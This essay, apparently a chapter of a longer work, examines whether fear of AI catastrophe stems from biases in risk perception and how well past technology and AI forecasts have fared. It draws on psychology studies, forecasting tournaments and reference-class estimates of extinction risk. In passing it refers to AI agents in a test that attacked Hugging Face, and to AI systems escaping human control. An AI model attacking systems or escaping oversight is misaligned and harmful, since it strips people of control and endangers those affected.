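People who read about the break-in at Hugging Face had to judge its danger largely by intuition. Some critics of AI warnings distrust that intuition. They argue that a danger seems larger than it is when it is new, hard to understand and horrible to imagine, and that AI is all three. A 2026 column on the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie compares the fear of AI with the fears of grey goo and Frankenfood, and concludes that "the scarier the coinage, the less anyone checks the maths behind it".

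Psychologists began testing this kind of claim in the 1970s. They could check some fears against death statistics, whereas historians of technology panics often have to argue about whether a fear was justified.

### Deaths from 41 causes

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues made 106 pairs from 41 causes of death, ranging from botulism to heart disease. They asked 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, which cause in each pair killed more Americans and how many times as many it killed.

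| Killed more people | Killed fewer people | True ratio | Students who were right | League members who were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Homicide | 1.3 | 32% | 30% |
| Stroke | All accidents | 1.85 | 20% | 23% |
| All disease | All accidents | 15 | 57% | 79% |
| Asthma | Tornadoes | 21 | 42% | 68% |
| Lightning | Botulism | 52 | 37% | 45% |
| Smallpox vaccine | Smallpox | No smallpox deaths | 26% | 56% |

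Most people chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many as the other, but they made some large errors. The students typically answered that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes, although strokes killed nearly twice as many as accidents. About three-quarters of them thought smallpox killed more Americans than the smallpox vaccine did, although nobody in the country had died of smallpox since 1949.

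Lichtenstein and her colleagues explained many of these errors by availability, meaning that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. For example, a tornado makes the news, while a death from asthma usually doesn't. Later research has found only limited evidence that people's errors mirror distortions in news coverage, so other influences probably matter too. In further experiments, Lichtenstein and her colleagues found that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, and that warning them about their biases did not help.

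These results support one of the critics' claims, that a vivid danger can seem much more common than it is. They provide little evidence about how people judge new dangers, because tornadoes, murder and smallpox are all old ones.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Baruch Fischhoff, a member of the same team, led a study published the same year that dealt with newness and dread directly. Seventy-six League members judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns and swimming. They also rated each risk on nine scales, including how new it was, whether people could control it, whether they took it voluntarily, and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers. Participants considered most of the risks unacceptably high, and how risky they thought an activity was had little to do with how beneficial they thought it was.

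Ratings on some scales tended to rise and fall together. In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarized the pattern with two factors, dread and "unknown risk". A hazard scores high on dread if people find it uncontrollable, deadly and capable of killing many at once. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by scientists. People saw more risk in hazards they dreaded and wanted stricter regulation of them. Nuclear power scored high on both factors.

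Slovic also reported how different groups ranked the 30 activities and technologies by risk. League members and students put nuclear power first, while 15 professionals in risk assessment put it twentieth. The professionals considered X-rays and surgery more dangerous than the others did, and their ranking closely followed the number of annual deaths from each activity.

League members and students ranked nuclear power first for risk because they were thinking about a very bad year, in which many of them expected more than 10,000 deaths. When the researchers asked them to estimate deaths in an average year, they gave nuclear power the lowest figure of all 30, so the ranking does not show that they had the facts wrong.

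The two groups were therefore answering somewhat different questions. Suppose one technology kills ten people every year, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 and otherwise kills nobody. Both kill ten people a year on average, but it can be reasonable to worry more about the second. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, says it is not entirely accurate to call the public's judgments irrational, because people consider possible catastrophes, control and threats to future generations as well as expected deaths.

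This is a good defense of people's priorities, but it doesn't show that they estimated the worst case correctly. A group convened by United Nations agencies estimated that the worst nuclear accident so far, at Chernobyl in 1986, may eventually kill about 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. The argument over AI catastrophe is also about the worst case, so the number of people AI kills in an ordinary year can't settle it.

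### How much the two factors explain

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that dread and unfamiliarity explain only about a fifth of the variation in how individuals rate risks. But Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including artificial intelligence, and found that the nine scales explained 81.8% of the variation.

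Both figures can be right, because Hussain and his co-authors predicted the average rating of each risk, and averaging removes most of the differences between people. Suppose the scales account for differences between hazards with a variance of 1, and personal quirks add a variance of 4. For a single person's ratings, the scales explain

1 / (1 + 4) = 20%.

If researchers average the ratings of 100 people, the variance from quirks shrinks to 4/100, or 0.04, and the same scales explain

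1 / (1 + 0.04) ≈ 96%.

The theory is therefore much better at predicting which hazards a population will fear than why one person fears AI.

Unfamiliarity is also the weaker of the two factors. Hussain and colleagues found that a single factor, close to dread, explained far more of the variation in people's judgements than any other, and that the second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), a study of American attitudes to Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, found that control and voluntary exposure formed a third factor for half of these hazards. The argument that people overrate the risks of AI because it is new therefore relies on the less dependable factor.

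### Where people place AI

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) used the nine scales to compare generative AI with six other digital hazards. In April 2025 they surveyed 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology. The table gives the workers' average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| Hazard | Riskiness | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
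|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of online credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least familiar hazard, yet the workers rated only web browsing as less risky. Workers who found AI more unfamiliar also did not rate it as riskier (the correlation was −0.05). These results show no sign that unfamiliarity makes AI seem more dangerous than it is. Dread had a correlation of 0.47 with perceived risk, so it accounted for about 22% of the variance between individuals, close to Sjöberg's figure.

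However, Carbone and colleagues defined generative AI as a tool for producing text, images and video, with ChatGPT as an example, and did not ask about extinction, so the workers were not judging the danger Hubinger warns about.

Polls about extinction get very different answers depending on the question. According to Rethink Priorities (2024), a research group, Americans' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common single answer was about 1%. But when the group asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of extinction in the next hundred years, an estimated 9% mentioned AI. Climate change came up in 58% of answers, nuclear weapons in 42% and pandemics in 37%. In a 2023 YouGov poll that offered a list of threats and let people pick up to three, about 17% chose AI or robots, and 55% chose nuclear war.

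If the yearly risk is constant, the typical American's estimate of a 15% risk by 2100 works out to about 0.2% a year, a fifth of the rate implied by Hubinger's minimum of 10% in a decade.

Even the 15% may not reflect a real belief. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, an online report on a poll about existential risk, warns that many people asked for a probability will give a number, sometimes a high one, even if they had never thought of the danger. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) found a similar problem in *Judged Lethality* when they asked people how deadly various illnesses were in four mathematically equivalent ways. The ranking of the illnesses stayed much the same and fairly close to the official statistics, but the absolute estimates varied enormously. The public's ranking of AI below nuclear war is therefore probably more trustworthy than the 15% figure.

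Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, also asked about extinction or severe disempowerment. Their 89 respondents had chosen to attend an event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote, so their answers are a poor guide to public opinion.

### How alarm spreads

Public fear of AI could still grow quickly, whatever the danger. George Gaskell and his colleagues compared European and American attitudes to genetically modified food in a study published in 1999. According to TechCentral.ie, the lesson is that the volume of media coverage, rather than the underlying risk, predicts public fear. A comparison of two regions can't prove this, because Europeans and Americans differed in other ways too. Europeans, for example, had just been through the mad cow disease scandal. If the lesson is right, heavy coverage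 can explain why people are afraid, but in Mazur's audit of past warnings, the amount of coverage had no bearing on whether a warning was valid.

Also in 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how such a fear can reinforce itself, a process they called an availability cascade. A few people express alarm and reporters repeat it. The danger then comes to mind more easily, so more people find it plausible and say so. Some go along because they assume the others know something, and some keep their doubts private to avoid seeming callous. Activists and companies can speed up the process by publicizing suitable cases.

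One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a buried chemical dump. In 1978 residents learned about the waste and began a campaign that drew national coverage. The government moved hundreds of families out, and in 1980 Congress passed a law to clean up such sites. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the alarm went well beyond the evidence of harm to health.

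A cascade makes agreement less informative. Suppose ten people warn of a danger, and each is twice as likely to warn if the danger is real as if it isn't. If they judged independently, their combined likelihood ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them copied the first, the ratio is only 2. But repetition can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. It can also spread reassurance, as when people dismiss AI risk because everyone they know finds it silly.

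Kuran and Sunstein also worried that cascades draw attention away from other problems. That has not happened with AI so far, according to experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi that the University of Zurich announced in 2025. People who had read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained concerned about the harm it does now.

### Disasters nobody has experienced

Availability can also make people underestimate a danger, because a disaster that has never happened leaves no examples to recall. Geographers cited by Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people judged floods, earthquakes and droughts more accurately when these were frequent and when the last bad one was recent. Someone who lives for 30 years beside a river with a 1% yearly chance of a severe flood has a 74% chance of never seeing one in that time.

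Insurance sales follow the same pattern. The United States began offering subsidized flood insurance in 1968, but few homeowners bought it until Congress made it a condition of many mortgages in 1973. The economist Justin Gallagher later found that sales rose by about 9% in communities that had just been flooded. The increase disappeared within about nine years as people's memories faded, although the risk of flooding had not fallen.

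In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) used insurance experiments to examine why people don't protect themselves against rare but severe losses. A 1 in 4 chance of losing $40 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10,000 both average out to a $10 loss. When people were offered fairly priced insurance against losses like these, they more often insured against the small, likely loss than the large, unlikely one. Many seem to treat a sufficiently low probability as zero.

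This seems to contradict the finding that people overestimate rare causes of death. Ralph Hertwig and his colleagues offered a partial explanation in 2004. They gave some participants a written description of a gamble and its probabilities, and let others learn about the same gamble by trying it repeatedly on a computer. Those who read the description gave a rare outcome too much weight in their choices, while those who learned from experience gave it too little, partly because many had never seen it occur.

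AI exposes people to both effects. They know about AI catastrophe only from descriptions, some of them vivid, which may lead them to overrate the risk. They also use chatbots every day without being harmed, which may make the technology feel safer than its future versions will be.

Yudkowsky applied this research to extinction in a 2008 chapter, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. He suggested that people tend to underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. Experience of smaller disasters may not help, because people who have lived through small floods may treat them as the worst that can happen. He also cited a study in which researchers asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people's concern hardly grows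 with the number of victims, they won't take a threat to eight billion people much more seriously than a threat to eight million.

But the chapter also offers support to critics of AI warnings. Yudkowsky described an experiment in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the probability of both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher figures, although two events together can never be more probable than one of them alone. The invasion made the break easier to imagine. For the same reason, a detailed story about how AI escapes human control can seem more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely.

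### What a bias can show

Researchers could measure the errors in the 1978 experiment because they could compare people's estimates with death certificates. The students thought tornadoes killed about 2.8 times as many people as asthma, but asthma killed 21 times as many as tornadoes, so they were wrong by a factor of 58. The League members were wrong by a factor of only 6 on the same question. There is no reason to correct Hubinger's 10% by either factor, or to assume that any error in it is an overestimate. Dividing it by 58 would give 0.17%, and dividing it by 6 would give 1.7%.

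A bias can still explain how someone came to believe something without good evidence. A person who realizes that their fear of AI comes mainly from films and headlines should stop treating that fear as evidence and use the estimate they would have made without it. The same applies to someone who feels safe mainly because nothing terrible has happened yet.

Findings about the public are a poor guide to how specialists judge risk, because specialist knowledge may prevent some errors and cause others. AI experts see less risk and more benefit in AI than the public does, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which makes them similar in one respect to the professionals who ranked nuclear power twentieth. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and the existential threat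 was not the main answer, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* That is compatible with the 5% chance that the typical respondent gave in the AI Impacts survey, since a person can worry most about a more likely harm.

Among AI experts, though, those less familiar with safety research tend to be less concerned. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 41% of experts less familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the term. Learning about safety research may have made experts more worried, but those who were already worried may also have been more likely to study it.

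The professionals who assessed nuclear power could use accident records and yearly death tolls. AI specialists have no such record for AI catastrophe, so their expertise may not give them the same advantage over the public. Forecasters who specialize in AI risk may also have biases of their own. Yudkowsky warned in his chapter that anyone who knows enough about biases can find one to blame for any argument they dislike, and he advised looking for factual errors first. A critic who thinks dread has distorted Hubinger's judgment still has to find the mistake in his reasons, starting with his claim that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

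## Scored forecasts of how fast technologies arrive and what they change

Someone who isn't swayed by dread can still misjudge how fast a technology will develop. Critics of AI warnings often argue that major technologies arrive later than people predict and change less at first. A forecast of AI catastrophe relies on a prediction about technology, so it would contain the same error. Philip Ball makes a version of this argument when he objects that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong.

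Forecasters can be wrong about capability (what AI systems will be able to do, and when), adoption (how quickly people will use them) or harm (what damage they will do). Forecasters' track records on the three are very different, and critics often treat evidence about adoption as evidence about harm.

### Amara's law

Critics usually sum up the argument with Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates it to 1978 and credits Roy Amara, who was president of the Institute for the Future, a California forecasting organization. In 1965, the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider had already quoted a "modern maxim" that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten. According to the quotation collection WIST (2023), Bill Gates changed the periods to two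 and ten years in a 1996 book.

The second half of Amara's law, that people underestimate a technology's long-run effects, is less helpful to critics. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) says excited people expect too much at first because they forget mundane obstacles, and too little later because they overlook how the effects compound. Suppose a technology's effect doubles every two years, but a forecaster expects it to grow each year by five times its starting size. The forecaster expects 21 times the starting effect after four years, when the true figure is 4, and 101 times after twenty years, when the true figure is 1,024.

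Amara thought of the saying as a rule of thumb, according to his former colleague Paul Saffo, whom the science writer Matt Ridley quotes in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*. Ridley cites President Clinton, who said in 2000 that our grandchildren might know cancer only as a constellation, because scientists had drafted the human genome. Ten years later the genome had led to little of medical use. The economist Paul Krugman made the opposite mistake in 1998, when he predicted that by 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Ridley guesses that people expect too much of a technology's first ten years, too little of its first twenty, and about the right amount of its first fifteen.

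Ridley chose his examples to fit his rule, and nobody can apply it without a starting date. If the current wave of AI began with the 2012 advances in neural networks, it is 14 years old, and skeptics may be about to underestimate it. If it began with ChatGPT in November 2022, it is not yet four, and believers are probably expecting too much.

### Audits of predicted inventions

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Experts did little better than non-experts, and predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

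The best-known list of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale and counted it as accurate if its average rating was "good" or better. About 45% met that standard. The highest-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, while the lowest-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The futurist Andy Hines also assessed the list, and judged 49% of the forecasts clearly fulfilled and another 25% close.

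Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reads their book as claiming that 90% to 95% of the innovations would arrive in time. He admits that the wording is ambiguous, and that nobody polled other experts in 1967 to find out how bold the forecasts were. A forecaster's hit rate depends heavily on how bold the predictions are. In Dan Luu's audit of well-known futurists, the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones.

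A critic who applies the 45% to AI ignores Albright's main result, that accuracy varied widely by field. Albright sorted the innovations into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. He attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967, when computing equipment was steadily becoming more powerful and cheaper. The economist John Kay similarly argues, about the same list, that someone who had projected the pace of 1966 forward would have expected far too much progress in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

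Those who expect powerful AI soon can't simply cite the 80% as support either, because cheap communication continued an existing trend, while AI that outperforms people at everything may need ideas that nobody has had yet. Audits of this kind also find too much optimism more easily than too little, because they check only the inventions that someone predicted and miss those that arrived unpredicted.

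### Self-driving cars and solar power

People often cite self-driving cars as a technology that arrived late. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none by the end of 2020. Waymo's driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but humans still do nearly all the world's driving. Ridley had predicted in his column that reports of disappointment would appear within ten years, and that the pessimists would look foolish ten years after that.

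Forecasters made the opposite mistake about solar power: they underestimated how fast its cost would fall. In 2022 Rupert Way and his colleagues at Oxford examined 2,905 projections of that fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. The cost fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years that is a drop of about 80%, compared with 23% under the average projection.

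Solar panels are useful as soon as they are cheap enough, and factories learn to make them more cheaply with practice. A driverless car has to cope with rare situations in which one mistake can kill someone. AI has improved steadily, as solar power has, but it resembles the driverless car in jobs where an error is serious. It is debatable which comparison suits AI catastrophe. An AI system trying to break into computers can fail many times and still succeed, but killing everyone would probably take a long series of steps while people tried to stop it.

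### Predictions of human-level AI

Early forecasts about AI itself have a poor record. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in the 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took about forty. Open Philanthropy also cites the mathematician I.J. Good, who guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about 13 to 30 years, or until 1989 at the latest.

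Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 implied a date for AI with roughly human abilities, and they reduced each to a single year. The dates often differed by fifty years. They found some support for the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away, since 34 of the 95 predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead. They did not find support for another joke, that researchers expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 22% of the predictions they could test fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

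Fifteen of the dates had already passed, and all fifteen predictions were wrong. This is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction with an earlier date had to be wrong. The other 80 had not yet been tested.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded how each prediction was justified, not who made it, so some people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again.

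| Who made the prediction | Share expecting human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | Share expecting it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but the people who had chosen to work on general AI were the most optimistic about it. This is a reason to discount their predicted dates somewhat, since people seldom spend a career on a goal they think is unachievable. The same reasoning applies to predictions by employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

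Armstrong and Sotala also advise being much less certain about any date for AI, and this advice does not depend on the spreadsheet. But it doesn't favor the critics, because a wider range of dates makes early arrival more probable as well as late arrival.

### The 2022 tournament

The best evidence about more recent forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the 169 participants as a mix of experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to the institute, they made the last changes to their forecasts by 31 October, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

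The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, according to Longterm Wiki. Nobody can score those forecasts, but the participants also answered questions with nearer deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had been resolved. The table gives the probability each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

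| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. One piece would favor the experts by about 2.5 to 1, while four independent results would favor them by about 65 to 1.

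The participants expected too much of green technology, as Amara's law would suggest, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

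The participants who did best on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the others. The superforecasters' failure to predict the Olympiad result is therefore little reason to prefer the experts' 3% estimate, and their good record elsewhere is little support for their own 0.38%. Whether skill at ordinary forecasts carries over to forecasts of extinction is a separate dispute.

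### Forecasts made since 2025

Many forecasters still expected too little progress after that surprise. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems on a programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. There were only 15 hard problems, though, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, compared with three for earlier models combined.

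The panel also forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organization METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

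Mathematics has produced the largest jump. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch had by then corrected errors in the test and cut the tier from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but these changes could not plausibly explain most of the rise. Only 23% of the panel's experts had expected AI to solve FrontierMath by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*.

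Tests like these favor AI because they have clear questions and answers that a computer can check. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores a more varied set of ten predictions from January 2026. Its author had given half of them an 80% chance of coming true by the end of the year and the other half a 20% chance. By August, AI systems had solved the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game. They had also proved new theorems, although perhaps not written them up well enough for a top journal. No AI had organized a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether one could manage a child's birthday party. The author estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but warned that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

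### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters have overestimated the pace of AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, have compared it with events and estimated that real progress has run at roughly 65% to 75% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event the scenario places in December 2027 would happen between late 2028 and mid-2029. This is a real error, but a small one for anyone worried about the next ten years.

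According to FutureSearch (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI forecasts to later dates during 2025, then back to earlier ones in early 2026. Their group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier still.

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the expected date for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus moved later, to August 2028. Some slippage is normal, because every month without such a system rules out another early date. The question also requires one system to pass several specific tests, so a delay on any one of them postpones the date. Still, people who thought progress in 2026 was bringing AGI rapidly closer should have expected the date to move earlier.

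Over a longer period, most forecasts have moved earlier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two surveys of AI researchers, taken a year apart, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap between 2047 and 2116 partly to the time businesses need to adopt AI. But respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, so the wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap.

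Businesses provide better evidence that adoption is slow. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 37% of companies saw any effect of AI on their operating profits, a share that had not risen from a year earlier. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. The first half of Amara's law fits these results well, even though AI capability has grown faster than most forecasters expected.

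### Which error bears on catastrophe

Slow adoption is good evidence against a forecast of mass unemployment next year. It is weaker evidence against the catastrophe that Hubinger fears, because a system could escape control before anyone sells it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in a test, not working for customers. Adoption matters more for other dangers. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI might cause a serious disaster, the most common answers were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. For example, AI can't cause a blackout by making an error in running a power grid unless somebody has put it in charge of the grid.

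An error in forecasting AI capability mostly changes when the danger is expected. If AI far more capable than people arrives in 2050, Hubinger's ten-year forecast is wrong, but the danger may only have been postponed. The delay would still be valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control such systems. A late median date also doesn't rule out an early arrival. The panel's median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects that to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, which implies an overall chance of about 20% by 2039.

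The panel's answers also suggest how much the speed of progress matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They estimated this both for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans by then.

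| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose someone accepts these figures and considers only the two worlds. If they give rapid progress a 20% chance, their estimate for 2100 is 3.6%. If the surprises of the past few years persuade them to raise that chance to 50%, the estimate rises to 6%. If a critic shows them that progress will be slow, it falls to 2%.

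Hubinger's forecast is much higher than this would suggest. He gives extinction alone at least a 10% chance within a decade, while the median expert, even assuming that AI will match the best humans by 2030, gives a lesser disaster only a 5% chance by 2050. Faster progress can't explain that difference, so he and the typical panelist must disagree about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them.

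Forecasts of harm have the thinnest record of the three. Wise found that people predict a technology's effects less accurately than the technology itself. Ehrlich was right that the population would keep growing but wrong about the famines. Wise's result doesn't show whether forecasters tend to expect too much harm or too little, so it is a reason for less confidence in both Hubinger's 10% and a critic's 0.1%.

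Events may settle some forecasts of smaller harms. The panel's median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. The experts' answers imply roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. But it would be ambiguous evidence about the chance of a larger disaster, because some panelists expect it would lead governments to impose protections in time to prevent one.

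## Estimates of AI catastrophe from competing reference classes

A starting estimate for AI catastrophe must either use one of these records or combine several. In 2023 Freitas-Groff gathered the records he thought relevant to superhuman AGI, and as far as he knew, he was the first to try. He calls the result rough and non-academic and asks readers not to treat it as definitive.

### Freitas-Groff's three main classes

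Freitas-Groff asked how likely superhuman AGI is to cause human extinction and what share of humanity's resources it would come to control. His extinction figures exclude cases where people survive but permanently lose control, so they cover only some AI catastrophes.

The table gives his estimates for the first fifty years. Within each class he averaged several figures, giving more weight to those he found more relevant. An arithmetic mean is an ordinary average. A geometric mean multiplies the figures together and takes a root, which gives small figures much more influence.

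| Reference class | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction risks | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Species displaced by a more capable one | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |

The known risks include asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war, climate change and engineered diseases. The highest estimate, about 1 in 89,000 a year, is for a bioterror attack that kills eight billion people. It was extrapolated from a curve fitted to much smaller attacks. The lowest, 10⁻⁶⁶⁰, is an upper bound on the chance that the vacuum of space collapses.

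Freitas-Groff thinks these figures are probably too low for AGI, because an asteroid isn't pursuing a goal and would kill everyone only by accident. But he also thinks they could be too high, because scientists have good evidence that a large enough asteroid could wipe out humanity, while the case that AGI could do so still rests mostly on argument.

### One history counted three ways

Freitas-Groff went through Wikipedia's timeline of inventions and picked out those he could imagine leading to something like extinction. None did, so he used the formula for a record with no events, 0.5/(n + 1).

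| What he counted | Number of cases the estimate implies | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Single inventions | 81 | 0.61% |
| Distinct categories of invention | 9 | 5.0% |
| Past technologies he would have expected to find threatening | About 7 | 6.33% |

He got the 6.33% by working out what share of today's emerging technologies come with a plausible claim of extinction risk, then using that share to estimate how many past technologies would have seemed equally threatening. Grouping the inventions into categories instead gives 5.0%.

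The 0.61% estimate for single inventions and the 5.0% estimate for categories are roughly consistent, because each category contains several inventions. The 81 inventions fall into nine categories, an average of nine each, and nine inventions with a 0.61% risk apiece have a combined risk of 5.4%. Which estimate applies to AI depends on whether it is one invention or a family of them. It seems more like a family, since companies keep releasing new kinds of system, but then the systems that people have already used without a catastrophe should be counted too.

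Freitas-Groff regards these estimates as closer to an upper bound, partly because the formula ignores humanity's long survival. That is a weak reason to lower them, because humanity spent almost all of that time without any of the inventions that worry people now.

### Mammoths, apes and island birds

Many people who fear AI compare humanity with the animals that humans displaced. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. Freitas-Groff collected figures on how often a capable newcomer drives other species extinct.

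| Newcomer | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Genera of large animals that died out soon after people arrived | 67% |
| Humans | Species of large animals that died out soon after people arrived | 50% |
| Humans | Mammal species that could die out within 100 years | 16% |
| An average great ape species | The 50% divided by 8 | 6.25% |
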